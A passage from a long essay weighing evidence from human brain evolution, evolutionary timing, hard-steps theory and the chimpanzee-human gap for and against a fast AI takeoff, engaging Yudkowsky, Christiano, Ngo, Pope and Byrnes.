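This result follows from how the model defines survival and fertility. Every female has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and her fertility depends only on her follicles, so selection can act directly only on follicles. Selection can still act indirectly on brain size, because a larger brain can bring in energy that her body uses to grow follicles, which helps her have more offspring. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that an extra unit of brain lead to extra offspring by some route, direct or indirect.

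Biologists call the sum of the direct and indirect effects total selection. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, report that total selection on brain size in the model was usually positive early on, when brains were small, and became slightly negative once they reached human size. On this account, larger brains increased fitness on balance for much of the period, as Yudkowsky thought, but by the end they were slightly larger than selection favored.

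Brains could stay too large because genes in the model affect brain size only indirectly, by setting how much of the energy available for growth goes to each tissue at each age. Evolution stops when no change in this division would produce more offspring, which is close to Yudkowsky's rule about budgets. A slightly smaller brain would still be better, but the available mutations can't produce one without making other traits worse. If real brains evolved this way, their size is only a rough guide to the balance of benefits and drawbacks.

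The outcome also depended on the ancestors' body size. The same conditions that produced human brains from large-bodied ancestors could make brain size collapse if the ancestors were small-bodied. The formula a√B − cB cannot capture this effect, because its best brain size depends only on a and c.

A study before González-Forero's concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven the growth. It assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant and that the genetic links between traits stayed constant. González-Forero's model needs neither assumption, but González-Forero says only that it shows why human brain size could have evolved, not why it did. Some of the simulated histories are also unrealistic. Neanderthal brains reach their full size far too early, and those of *Homo ergaster*, an early African relative, swing between 750 g and more than 1,000 g before settling.

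### Childbirth, Neanderthals and the recent halt

The human brain evolved to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and then stopped growing. Yudkowsky considered whether this puts an upper limit on the returns to larger brains. It may not, because a baby's head has to pass through the birth canal. That could explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, even if such a person would be superintelligent.

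Yudkowsky doubted, however, that human heads are already at this limit. Some people have larger heads than average, and their mothers survived. Neanderthals, our close relatives, may have had larger brains than we do. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite several later Neanderthals with brains of 1,600 to 1,700 cm³. Yudkowsky inferred that selection has not strongly favored larger brains in our very recent past.

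Neither point is conclusive. Childbirth could become gradually more dangerous as heads get larger, which would make a larger brain a disadvantage long before birth became impossible. Neanderthals were also heavier, averaging about 70 kg against 63 kg for early *Homo sapiens*, according to an earlier draft by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, so some of the difference in brain size may reflect body size.

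Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* that, over the longer run, brains grew faster in more recent lineages, and that they grew mostly within species rather than in jumps from one species to the next. But according to Gavrilets and Vose, brain size has been stable or fallen slightly over the last 35,000 to 50,000 years. The draft by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles includes an estimate that it fell from about 1,450–1,500 cm³ to 1,350 cm³ within the last 3,000 years, although researchers dispute the timing and even whether the decline happened.

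Yudkowsky accepted that a halt or decline in brain size would be evidence of lower returns. People need not have become less intelligent, because their brains might have become more efficient. But if selection favored smaller brains as efficiency improved, then either extra thinking no longer added many offspring or extra tissue no longer added much thinking. This is consistent with how he read the earlier growth, but a weakness of the method is that it infers the return from changes in brain size. Nobody has independently measured how many offspring an extra gram of brain brought at any point.

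In Gavrilets and Vose's model, the benefits of a large brain shrink relative to its drawbacks as social success brings men fewer additional children, which is one reason the return might fall. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that knowledge can keep growing after brains reach their biological limits, because people can specialise and spend longer in education. A society could then become much more capable while its members' brains stayed the same size.

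Whatever made large brains advantageous for our ancestors did not apply to all their relatives. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cm³. *Homo naledi*, in southern Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 cm³ and lived at the same time as Neanderthals.

### Returns in ability and returns in offspring

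Yudkowsky pointed out that a larger brain affects fitness in two steps. The brain adds ability, and the ability adds offspring. The case for a fast takeoff depends on the first step, but fossils are evidence only about the two combined. Even a perfect record of brain sizes and birth rates would not show how much ability a larger brain adds.

In the worked example, the benefit in offspring rises as the square root of brain size, but this could result from very different returns in ability. Ability might rise as the square of brain size, and offspring as the fourth root of ability, in which case returns in ability are increasing. Or ability might rise as the fourth root of brain size, and offspring as the square of ability, in which case returns in ability diminish steeply. Selection favours the same brain size in both cases because the benefit in offspring is the same.

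Both kinds of mismatch are realistic. In a contest for mates, a male who is only slightly cleverer than his rivals may win most of the time and have many more offspring. But John von Neumann, whom many regarded as the cleverest person of his time, had only one child.

The energy models do not fill this gap. They assume that the brain spends energy on learning and remembering skills, so adult skill is proportional to brain size if remembering each unit of skill takes the same amount of energy. In the draft by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, the fitted amount is higher for Neanderthals than for *Homo erectus*, so Neanderthals in the model have brains 45 per cent larger but only 7 per cent more skill. The researchers suggest that later species may have learned more complex skills rather than many more skills, but the model doesn't measure complexity.

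Comparisons between living people come closer to the first step, but they are also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky put the correlation between brain size and measured IQ at about 0.3, so differences in size account for about 9 per cent of the variation in IQ. Even that may overstate the effect of size, since childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites could affect both. Von Neumann did not seem to have a brain even twice the average size, so Yudkowsky thought something other than size was much more likely to explain von Neumann's productivity. Brains 25 per cent larger than average are within the normal human range, so that much extra tissue does not by itself produce superintelligence.

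Yudkowsky's main conclusion was that gains in intelligence had not required exponentially more hardware, contrary to the argument for a fizzle. Human evolution did not need brains a hundred times larger, even to run five million years' worth of better algorithms. This is good evidence that large gains don't always need enormous amounts of extra hardware. It is weaker evidence against logarithmic returns, because algorithms improved at the same time and no one can say how many equal gains separate *Australopithecus* from us. If there were only two, each could have taken a doubling of brain size, which would fit logarithmic returns.

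He also suggested that larger brains and better algorithms had each favoured the evolution of the other, since a better algorithm is worth more in a larger brain. If our ancestors had been limited to brains the size of a spider's, many of the mutations that improved their thinking would have helped too little to spread.

An AI might go through something similar if its developers ran it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. The extra hardware could raise the return on every other improvement, perhaps enough to move the AI's k from below one to above one. Yudkowsky thought this was possible but saw very little way to estimate how likely it was.

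## What the pace of human evolution shows about returns

Yudkowsky also used the timing of human evolution as evidence. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. The second step took less time than the first, whereas we might expect it to have taken 32 million years if it had been ten times as hard for natural selection. He concluded that minds had not become steeply harder to improve as they got better, at least up to the human level, which counts against the intelligence fizzle.

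### What counts as a step

The three species are only convenient names, and nobody knows how much ability each step added. If the first interval added ten units of ability and the second added one, progress would have slowed from about 3.1 units per million years to about 0.6, even though the second interval was shorter.

Yudkowsky raised this problem himself. He answered that stone tools, campfires and the changes in the throat that made speech possible seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising pace, as brain size did. He admitted that this answer was hand-waving.

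He also reasoned that if returns had diminished sharply, a species in the lead would have slowed down and others would have had time to catch up. For example, our ancestors should have taken far longer to evolve complex grammar than simple strings of words, and chimpanzees should have started using simple strings in the meantime. Humans are the only species that builds cities, whereas none of the millions of poisonous species has left the others far behind.

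The lack of rivals has other possible explanations, though. People have driven many species to extinction and taken over the role of dominant tool-user. As Shulman and Bostrom argue in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), a civilisation might therefore usually find no equals on its planet even if they evolve easily. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, and that our ancestors then drove the others to extinction. Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, survived until about 40,000 years ago. But they are only a partial example of catching up, because they inherited most of their intelligence from ancestors they shared with us.

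### Time and selection pressure

Time is also a poor measure of how much selection took place. Suppose ability rose by one point in each of two intervals, but differences in intelligence affected the number of offspring ten times as strongly in the second. If we multiply the strength of selection by time, the first point took 3.2 units of selection and the second took 18. The second point was more than five times as hard to gain, although it took about half as long. If selection had been eighteen times as strong in the second interval, the second point would have been ten times as hard to gain.

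Yudkowsky thought selection on intelligence had almost certainly become stronger, because a contest between two people is more likely to depend on brains than one between two scorpions, which may depend on armour. He considered the possibility that this selection had become a thousand times stronger since *Homo erectus*, in which case the selection since then might be comparable to all earlier selection on brains.

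Human brains look mostly like enlarged chimpanzee brains, but intense selection could have taken place without leaving more obvious marks on their anatomy. Complex new organs need many mutations that depend on one another. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, selection can't favour B much until A is common, and a mutation that depends on both must wait longer still. Stronger selection spreads each mutation faster and lets more unrelated mutations spread at the same time, but dependent mutations still have to spread in order. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, which may be too few for new organs to evolve this way.

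Yudkowsky accepted that progress looks less impressive when compared with total selection than with time. He argued only that steady returns on selection could explain the record, and that there was little room for diminishing returns. He based this on population genetics.

### How a mutation spreads

Biologists describe a helpful mutation by its advantage, s. If carriers have on average 1.03 times as many children as other members of the population, s is 0.03, or 3%. For small advantages in a large population of N individuals,

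chance that the mutation spreads to everyone ≈ 2s

generations it takes to do so ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

A new mutation is unlikely to spread to the whole population because it begins in one individual, who may die young or leave no children who inherit it. If it does spread, its carriers take about ln(N)/s generations to grow from one individual to half the population, and the non-carriers then take about as long to disappear.

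Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the example of a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.51, so the mutation takes 2 × 11.51 ÷ 0.03, or about 768 generations. It has a 6% chance of spreading at all. In a population of the same size, smaller advantages fare much worse:

| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations to spread | Time at 20 years a generation |
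|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 768 | 15,000 years |
| 1% | 2% | 2,303 | 46,000 years |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,000 | 460,000 years |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 230,000 | 4.6 million years |

If the brain had become so hard to improve that a typical helpful mutation brought an advantage of 0.01% instead of 1%, not even one such mutation would have had time to spread since *Homo erectus*, and human evolution would almost have stopped. Yudkowsky therefore concluded that the advantage of each successful mutation could not have fallen very far. If geneticists found signs of enormous recent selection, he thought, we should infer that people are vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees, because that much selection must have achieved something.

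But the formulas limit only how small an advantage in offspring can be, and that advantage, like brain size, is a poor guide to the gain in ability. Suppose one point of ability brought 1% more offspring in the time of *Homo erectus* and 10% more later on. A later mutation that added a tenth of a point would have the same 1% advantage as an earlier one that added a whole point, and would spread just as fast. It would take ten of the later mutations to add as much ability as one earlier mutation, so returns in ability would have fallen tenfold even though each successful mutation brought the same advantage in offspring.

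Yudkowsky allowed for this in the case of sexual selection, where a tiny lead in intelligence can bring many more children. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly better, so he said we should discount any evolutionary gains that arose this way. The exception seems wider than he suggested, because a given gain in intelligence brings more offspring whenever selection on intelligence becomes stronger, whatever the cause. Yudkowsky thought such selection had almost certainly strengthened.

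The formulas also apply only once a mutation has appeared. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million letters of DNA, a particular mutation appears about once every 100 generations. If each appearance has a 6% chance of success, the average wait for a successful one is about 1,700 generations, which is longer than the 921 generations it then takes to spread. Helpful mutations could have become rarer as brains improved, even if those that succeeded were as helpful as before. If they had become a thousand times rarer, the fossils would probably show evolution slowing down, but stronger selection could have hidden a smaller decline.

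The pace of human evolution counts against returns that collapsed before brains reached the human level. But it fits moderately diminishing returns well, and even a tenfold rise in difficulty is possible if selection became strong enough. Yudkowsky therefore overstated the case when he wrote that only a "baroque" reading of the evidence would find diminishing returns.

### Stall or speed up

The intelligence of *Homo erectus* played no part in finding the next improvement to the brain, whereas an AI could use each improvement to search for the next. Yudkowsky reasoned that if evolution, a blind process of constant power, made steady gains, a process that becomes more powerful with every gain should speed up.

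An AI that is too weak to find worthwhile improvements would stall instead. An optimising compiler, for example, rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Running one on itself produces a faster compiler, but it uses the same methods, so running it on itself again achieves almost nothing. As in 2008, Yudkowsky expected few systems to stay between these outcomes for long, because an AI that was slowly improving itself without help would also be getting better at improving itself, and should eventually take off.

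How much an AI's self-improvement would speed up depends on the shape of the evolutionary curve. If capability A grows according to dA/dt = c × A^m, each doubling takes less time than the last only if m is above 1. Suppose that natural selection of constant strength raised A by the same amount every million years, and that an AI's power to improve itself is proportional to A. The AI's rate of progress is then also proportional to A, so m is exactly 1 and every doubling takes the same time.

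If ability instead grew as the square of time under constant selection, its growth rate was proportional to the square root of A. With self-improvement, m then becomes 1.5, and doubling times shrink rapidly. If ability grew only as the square root of time, m becomes 0, and the AI improves by the same amount each year. Fossils are too poor a guide to ability for us to tell which of these curves is right.

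The inference from human evolution to AI also depends on several assumptions:

- Selection on intelligence was about equally strong throughout. Yudkowsky pointed out that no innovation as basic as sexual reproduction changed how evolution worked in mammals, but that is compatible with much stronger selection on intelligence in particular.
- Minds do not suddenly become harder to improve just above the human level. No animal has evolved beyond that level, so evolution provides no direct evidence. Yudkowsky saw no reason for a barrier there, and thought that minds unable to multiply two three-digit numbers must leave plenty of room for improvement.
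- What was easy for natural selection is also fairly easy for engineers and AI systems.
- A more intelligent AI is correspondingly better at designing AI, as Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires.
- Progress depends mainly on thinking, and does not run short of something else, such as chips or experiments.

In 2013, Yudkowsky noted that every AI system so far had stalled without outside help, as he would have predicted. The steady progress of AI companies since then does not clearly test his argument, because human researchers and new chips have contributed to it throughout.

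### Evolutionary and engineering difficulty

Yudkowsky argued that improving a mind should be easier for engineers than for natural selection at every stage. Engineers can plan several steps ahead and design a part that will be useful only when another part is ready. Freely rotating wheels, for example, have evolved only about three times, because half a wheel is of little use. A programmer can write a program with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

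To illustrate what this implies, Yudkowsky imagined engineers taking eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they then needed another ninety years to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to *Homo erectus* and less than two million to go the rest of the way.

Even if engineering is easier than evolution at every stage, the last step may still take engineers longer than the earlier ones. Suppose the path to *Homo erectus* has a difficulty of 1,000 for evolution and 8 for engineers, and the last step has a difficulty of 10 for evolution and 9 for engineers. Engineers then have an easier time at both stages, but the last step takes them longer than everything before it.

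Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible but thought it unlikely, since nothing we have observed suggests such a pattern. Chimpanzees and people share most of their brain structures, and he compared human intelligence to the icing on a cake, which anyone who could make the cake should be able to add. This is a good reply if engineers build something like an animal's brain, but AI has not followed the order of evolution. Chess programs beat the world champion decades before any program could hold a good conversation. Yudkowsky wrote that if the eighty-and-ninety-year history came true, he would guess that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain.

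Evolution also had resources that engineers lack. It tested every design in the real world, on an enormous number of animals. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of this work, for instance by selecting directly for intelligence rather than parasite resistance, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

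So the case for AI depends on engineers having much better methods than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that the evidence for this has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. If that evidence were strong enough, we would hardly need the evolutionary argument to show that AI is feasible.

### The planets where nobody evolved

Our own history may also make intelligence look easier to evolve than it is. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asked how hard that was would live on a planet where it had happened. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, or anthropic bias.

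Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect. Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist is evidence for theories on which more observers like you exist. This favours the view that intelligence evolves easily so heavily that hardly any biological evidence could outweigh it, which some people see as a reason to reject the assumption. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. The fact that we evolved is then very weak evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, so we have to look at details such as timing.

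The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that our evolution depended on one or more "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Robin Hanson illustrated their timing with an analogy to picking locks. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone fails, but among the few who succeed, the two easy locks take little time and the three hard ones take roughly a quarter of an hour each. If the hardest lock took a million years on average, the people who succeeded would still have picked it in about a quarter of an hour.

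This happens because a very hard lock is about equally likely to open in any minute of the hour. Making it harder reduces the number of people who succeed, but barely changes when they do. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) derives the same result for evolution, where hard steps should on average be evenly spaced over a planet's habitable period, with a gap of the same average length between the last step and the end of the period.

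Earth may be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all, so five hard steps should be about 920 million years apart. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates as the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between them is 840 million years.

Yudkowsky concluded that the few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* were too short to include a hard step. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that a particular gap would be shorter than six million years is about 1 in 180. He thought even the roughly fifty million years from mouse-like ancestors to people were probably too short, though he allowed that a hard step might lie between spiders and lizards.

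The calculation is right, but it measures the time from one hard step to the next. If the last hard step took place in our own lineage, that interval may have begun with the first animals, even though the step itself came in the last few million years. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) likewise measure the time to language and intelligence from the previous major transition. A recent date would not be surprising, because people would start asking about the step soon after it produced them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore draw the weaker conclusion that at most one hard step has probably occurred since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Carter named "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as a hard step, and every list that Mills and colleagues surveyed included it.

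Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps, and that each development had to wait for the right environment. People, for example, need at least 53% of today's oxygen level, and the air has reliably contained that much only for about the last 9% of Earth's history. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter. The even spacing may also have an exception. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* suggests that a hard step could come sooner if it had to compete with a faster development that led to a dead end.

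The weaker conclusion still supports Yudkowsky's argument. If intelligence had needed a hundred hard steps, then even among planets that completed them all, only about 2 in 10 billion would have done so with a fifth of the habitable period to spare. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a long series of gains, such as the growth of human brains over millions of years. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved complex learning and tool use separately from us, so those abilities were probably not hard to evolve once nervous systems existed. But none of these animals reached human-level intelligence, and getting from their abilities to ours could still have required a single lucky breakthrough.

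*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats language as a bottleneck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe one way it could have been one. If grammar needed a particular combination of mutations, none useful without the others, selection could not have favoured them one at a time. With 30 such mutations, each as likely to be present as absent, the full combination would occur about once in a billion tries. Other researchers think language evolved gradually, as the eye did.

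Yudkowsky doubted that a hard step for evolution would be a permanent barrier for engineers. Complex cells and multicellular bodies may each have taken evolution about a billion years, but engineers routinely build complicated machines out of complicated parts. Engineers can also copy what evolution has produced. Today's language models learned grammar from text people wrote, so their developers did not need whatever luck the evolution of language may have required.

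## Whether the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a guide to AI

Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, whereas people have landed on the Moon. Yet the two species shared an ancestor only a few million years ago, and their brains still look much alike. Many people who expect a fast takeoff argue from this contrast:

1. A small change in brains made our ancestors vastly more powerful.
2. AI development resembles human evolution in the respects that mattered.
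3. So a small change in an AI system could make it vastly more powerful too.

The arguments from brain size and evolutionary time were about how steadily gains in ability accumulate. The argument from the gap between chimpanzees and humans is that gains can also come in a sudden jump.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a recent version of the argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that humans have no special brain part for engineering. Apart from some wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, the main visible difference from chimpanzees is that our brains are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains changed slowly, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the changes carried them past a threshold, much as a little more uranium can move a reactor's neutron multiplication factor from just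 below one to just above it, where the chain reaction grows. They expect AI to cross thresholds too, though they say nobody knows how close it is to one.

### Jumps and fast growth

A jump here means progress far above what anyone would have predicted by extending the earlier trend. Progress that stays on trend is continuous, even if the trend is steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous. The model it describes, by Tom Davidson, predicts extremely fast change without a jump. Davidson estimates that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year.

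Whether there was a jump also depends on what we measure. Light-emitting diodes date from around 1960, and a graph of their efficiency shows a sudden, large rise in the 1990s. A graph for lighting as a whole shows fairly steady progress, because other kinds of lamp had been improving all along. Similarly, in human evolution, brain size rose gradually over about three million years, while our ancestors' power over the rest of nature rose mostly at the very end. The dispute is about why this power rose so suddenly when brain size had grown gradually.

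### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans in a way that would not carry over to AI. Evolution selected chimpanzees for living as chimpanzees, not for technology, science or culture, which need only a few of the same abilities. Fairly simple changes could therefore have made them much better at technology without evolution ever favouring those changes.

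Evolution doesn't select for traits because they will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, even if their group gains a lot. When circumstances changed and selection began to favour such abilities, they could improve very quickly. But developers want useful AI at every stage, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. An AI at the chimpanzee stage of development would be nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought that if it had appeared in 2018, it would almost certainly have given its owners a decisive advantage over everyone else.

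The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah restated the argument with a hypothetical student who works on physics for years and then needs abstract algebra for a research project. The student learns it much faster than a beginner would because his physics courses included so much mathematics. A graph of his abilities would show a jump in algebra but not in physics. The jump would occur because he hadn't been studying algebra at all, not because he had been studying it badly. In Shah's view, culture likewise appeared suddenly because evolution had not been selecting for it. Developers who kept judging their systems by usefulness would therefore make continuous progress in it, even if they searched as clumsily as evolution did.

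Christiano pointed out that his explanation also limits how much we can learn from the gap. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that evolution's changing aims would produce a gap this large even if intelligence improved as smoothly as most technologies. The gap is then at most twice as likely if intelligence is prone to jumps, so someone who began by giving jumps a 20 per cent chance should end at no more than 33 per cent. If that chance was only 5 per cent, the same person could end as high as 83 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how likely evolution's changing aims were to produce the gap, and nobody has a good way to calculate that.

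In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because their intelligence isn't general. Evolution selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, but the same brains could also build nuclear power plants. Since evolution makes only a limited number of genetic changes at a time, he argued, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must improve it in many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, and he thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already had a wide but shallow generality. But he complained that Christiano had not explained how effort turns into ability and had simply assumed that smooth progress was the default.

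*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that since evolution takes small steps, a steep rise in ability suggests that there are "cliffs", where a slightly different design works far better. A commenter replied that evolution may have begun selecting for general intelligence very late. Ability could then have risen quickly but continuously, and would look like a jump only when compared with the hundreds of millions of years before.

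Yudkowsky's reply shows that a small change in a mind can have very wide effects, but not that developers would get all those effects in one step. A company looking for general intelligence might find a weak version first and sell it, whereas natural selection would not have favored a weak version that didn't help an animal reproduce.

Christiano's argument weakens if we compare people with one another. Von Neumann's brain was about the same size as other people's, but he was far better at science than most of them. Christiano agreed that evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees, so what it selected for explains less of this gap. He was also less sure of a gradual takeoff than his role in the debate suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

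### Why chimpanzees have so little culture

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. If the argument needs both and they are independent, it has a 15 per cent chance of holding in full. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought the dispute covered a small part of what matters. Shah denied that the argument needs developers to be so thorough.

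Chimpanzees are good at remembering things and at dealing with one another, but no other animal has anything like a simple language. Even parrots don't, although they can pronounce words. Ngo considered three possible reasons and guessed how likely each was to be the most important:

- Advanced culture isn't very useful to animals whose other mental skills are below the human level (40 per cent).
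- Evolution didn't select for it directly in such animals (45 per cent).
- It is too complex for such animals to acquire (15 per cent).

Of the explanations, a lack of selection fits Christiano's argument best. Language has to benefit both speaker and listener, and the speaker may lie or get nothing in return. But chimpanzees have evolved other kinds of altruism despite similar problems, and Ngo found it hard to see why culture would not have evolved too. He still considered this explanation the most likely, because he could imagine a few thousand years of deliberate breeding producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills.

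If culture wasn't useful until other skills had improved, usefulness itself rose suddenly, and developers who aim at usefulness could also see it jump. Suppose each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly. The skill then passes through about ten learners, on average, before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it passes through about twenty, and at 99 per cent about a hundred. Small improvements in copying make knowledge last much longer, which leaves more time to add to it. Across a whole culture the effect may be more gradual, because some skills are easier to copy than others. A species that was getting better at copying might acquire lasting skills one at a time, such as catching fish before building houses.

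Ngo also thought developers could overlook things as evolution did. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* set out the limits of simple ones. Computing power keeps growing during such a delay. If ideas and computing power are substitutes, meaning that one can replace the other, growth in computing power should smooth out the gaps between ideas. If they are complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits what the other can do, a late idea will arrive when more computing power is available and could bring a bigger jump. Ngo guessed that they used to be substitutes and were becoming complements.

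Modern developers also don't write abilities into an AI. They choose something they can measure and let a training program adjust the system to do better at it. GPT-3 learned to predict text, and its developers hoped that more useful skills would follow. This is closer to evolution than Christiano's picture suggests, because abilities can appear that nobody aimed for. On the other hand, people can make up for what an AI lacks. A program that writes code but can't test it is worth paying for if a programmer does the testing, while an animal that can find food but can't avoid predators soon dies. Ngo saw this as a reason to expect the economic value of AI to rise more smoothly than its abilities.

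### Gains that happen only once

Much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans may come from language and a larger population rather than from greater individual intelligence. No single person could get to the Moon, but there are far more people than chimpanzees, and speech and writing let them build on one another's thinking for centuries. Yudkowsky accepted in his 2013 report that the more of the gap these factors explain, the smaller the part better brains can have played. A species can begin to pool its knowledge only once, so an AI with a better mind than ours might not gain nearly as large an advantage over us as we gained over chimpanzees.

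Yudkowsky replied to this objection that communication isn't enough by itself, because chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also argued that people may be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold. They can't pass a complete skill to someone else, but AI systems might be able to, and might also run thousands of copies of an Einstein who share their thoughts.

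A sceptic can reply that the first 1 per cent matters most. To see how, suppose a society's achievements equal its population multiplied by the share of each person's knowledge that others can build on:

| Population | Share of knowledge that others can build on | Achievements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | none | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | all | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |

A thousand people who share 1 per cent of their knowledge would easily outperform a hundred million who share nothing. But a thousand who share everything would still lose to a hundred million who share 1 per cent, and a small group of AI systems with perfect communication might likewise lose to humanity. Better sharing could still bring large gains, since the hundred million would achieve a hundred times as much if they shared everything. Yudkowsky asked why, if only the first step from sharing nothing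 to sharing something counted, the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing.

The same objection can be made about abstract thought. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* has a fictional theorem that a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable, so there is no such thing as superintelligence. Yudkowsky found this much weaker than the argument from communication. With endless time and paper, someone who couldn't understand linear algebra could simulate von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

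His general answer was that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains keep coming. He could believe that our ancestors had crossed thresholds, but found it harder to believe that such a young species was already 99 per cent of the way past one, rather than 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent. People can't add hardware to their brains, rewrite their own code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without mistakes, and gaining any of these abilities might mean crossing another threshold.

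This is a good reason not to treat the human level as the limit, but it doesn't show how much crossing the next threshold would add. Yudkowsky conceded that records of growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains. AI also starts out past the biggest threshold that our ancestors may have crossed. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start.

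### Learning that died with each generation

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that we know why human abilities took off, and that the cause is absent from AI. A "sharp left turn" is a point when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields.

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reliably reach the next generation. Pope assumed that a brain makes two small updates a second, or more than 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. If culture preserved one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Our ancestors' brains could therefore improve smoothly for millions of years without much effect, and then transform the world once people could pass on enough of what they knew.

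AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training a few large models instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, reusing the computing power from all earlier models would add only about 11 per cent to the newest model's total. Pope concluded that there is no untapped source of efficiency that could make AI progress a billion times more efficient overnight.

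Quintin Pope compared evolution to a car company whose cars explode because its managers use landmines as hubcaps. Other car companies, he argued, have nothing to learn from it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* objects that if such a company had also built the best cars in the world, we should want to know. Pope replied that two situations with different causes can't teach us about each other, however similar they look. That is true if the causes are different, so his case depends on whether passing on knowledge was the whole cause of the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

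There are reasons to doubt Pope's explanation. Many animals can pass on more than their genes, for example by letting their young imitate them, yet only our ancestors took off. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that progress needs people to produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope's explanation covers mainly the sharing. If we lock some mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics. They don't need new data, because they can tell which of their ideas make sense.

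Byrnes thought that publicly available AI systems did not yet do this to any significant degree. A person who finds a mistake in a belief can drop it permanently, and later textbooks leave out what scientists have refuted. A language model could correct itself within a conversation, but it lost the correction when the conversation ended. This loss resembles the waste that Pope described in animals, and *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* calls such unused potential "slack". An AI that kept what it learned from millions of separate tasks might improve abruptly. But Byrnes gave no estimate of the gain, and it could be far smaller than the 100,000-fold difference that Pope calculated for culture.

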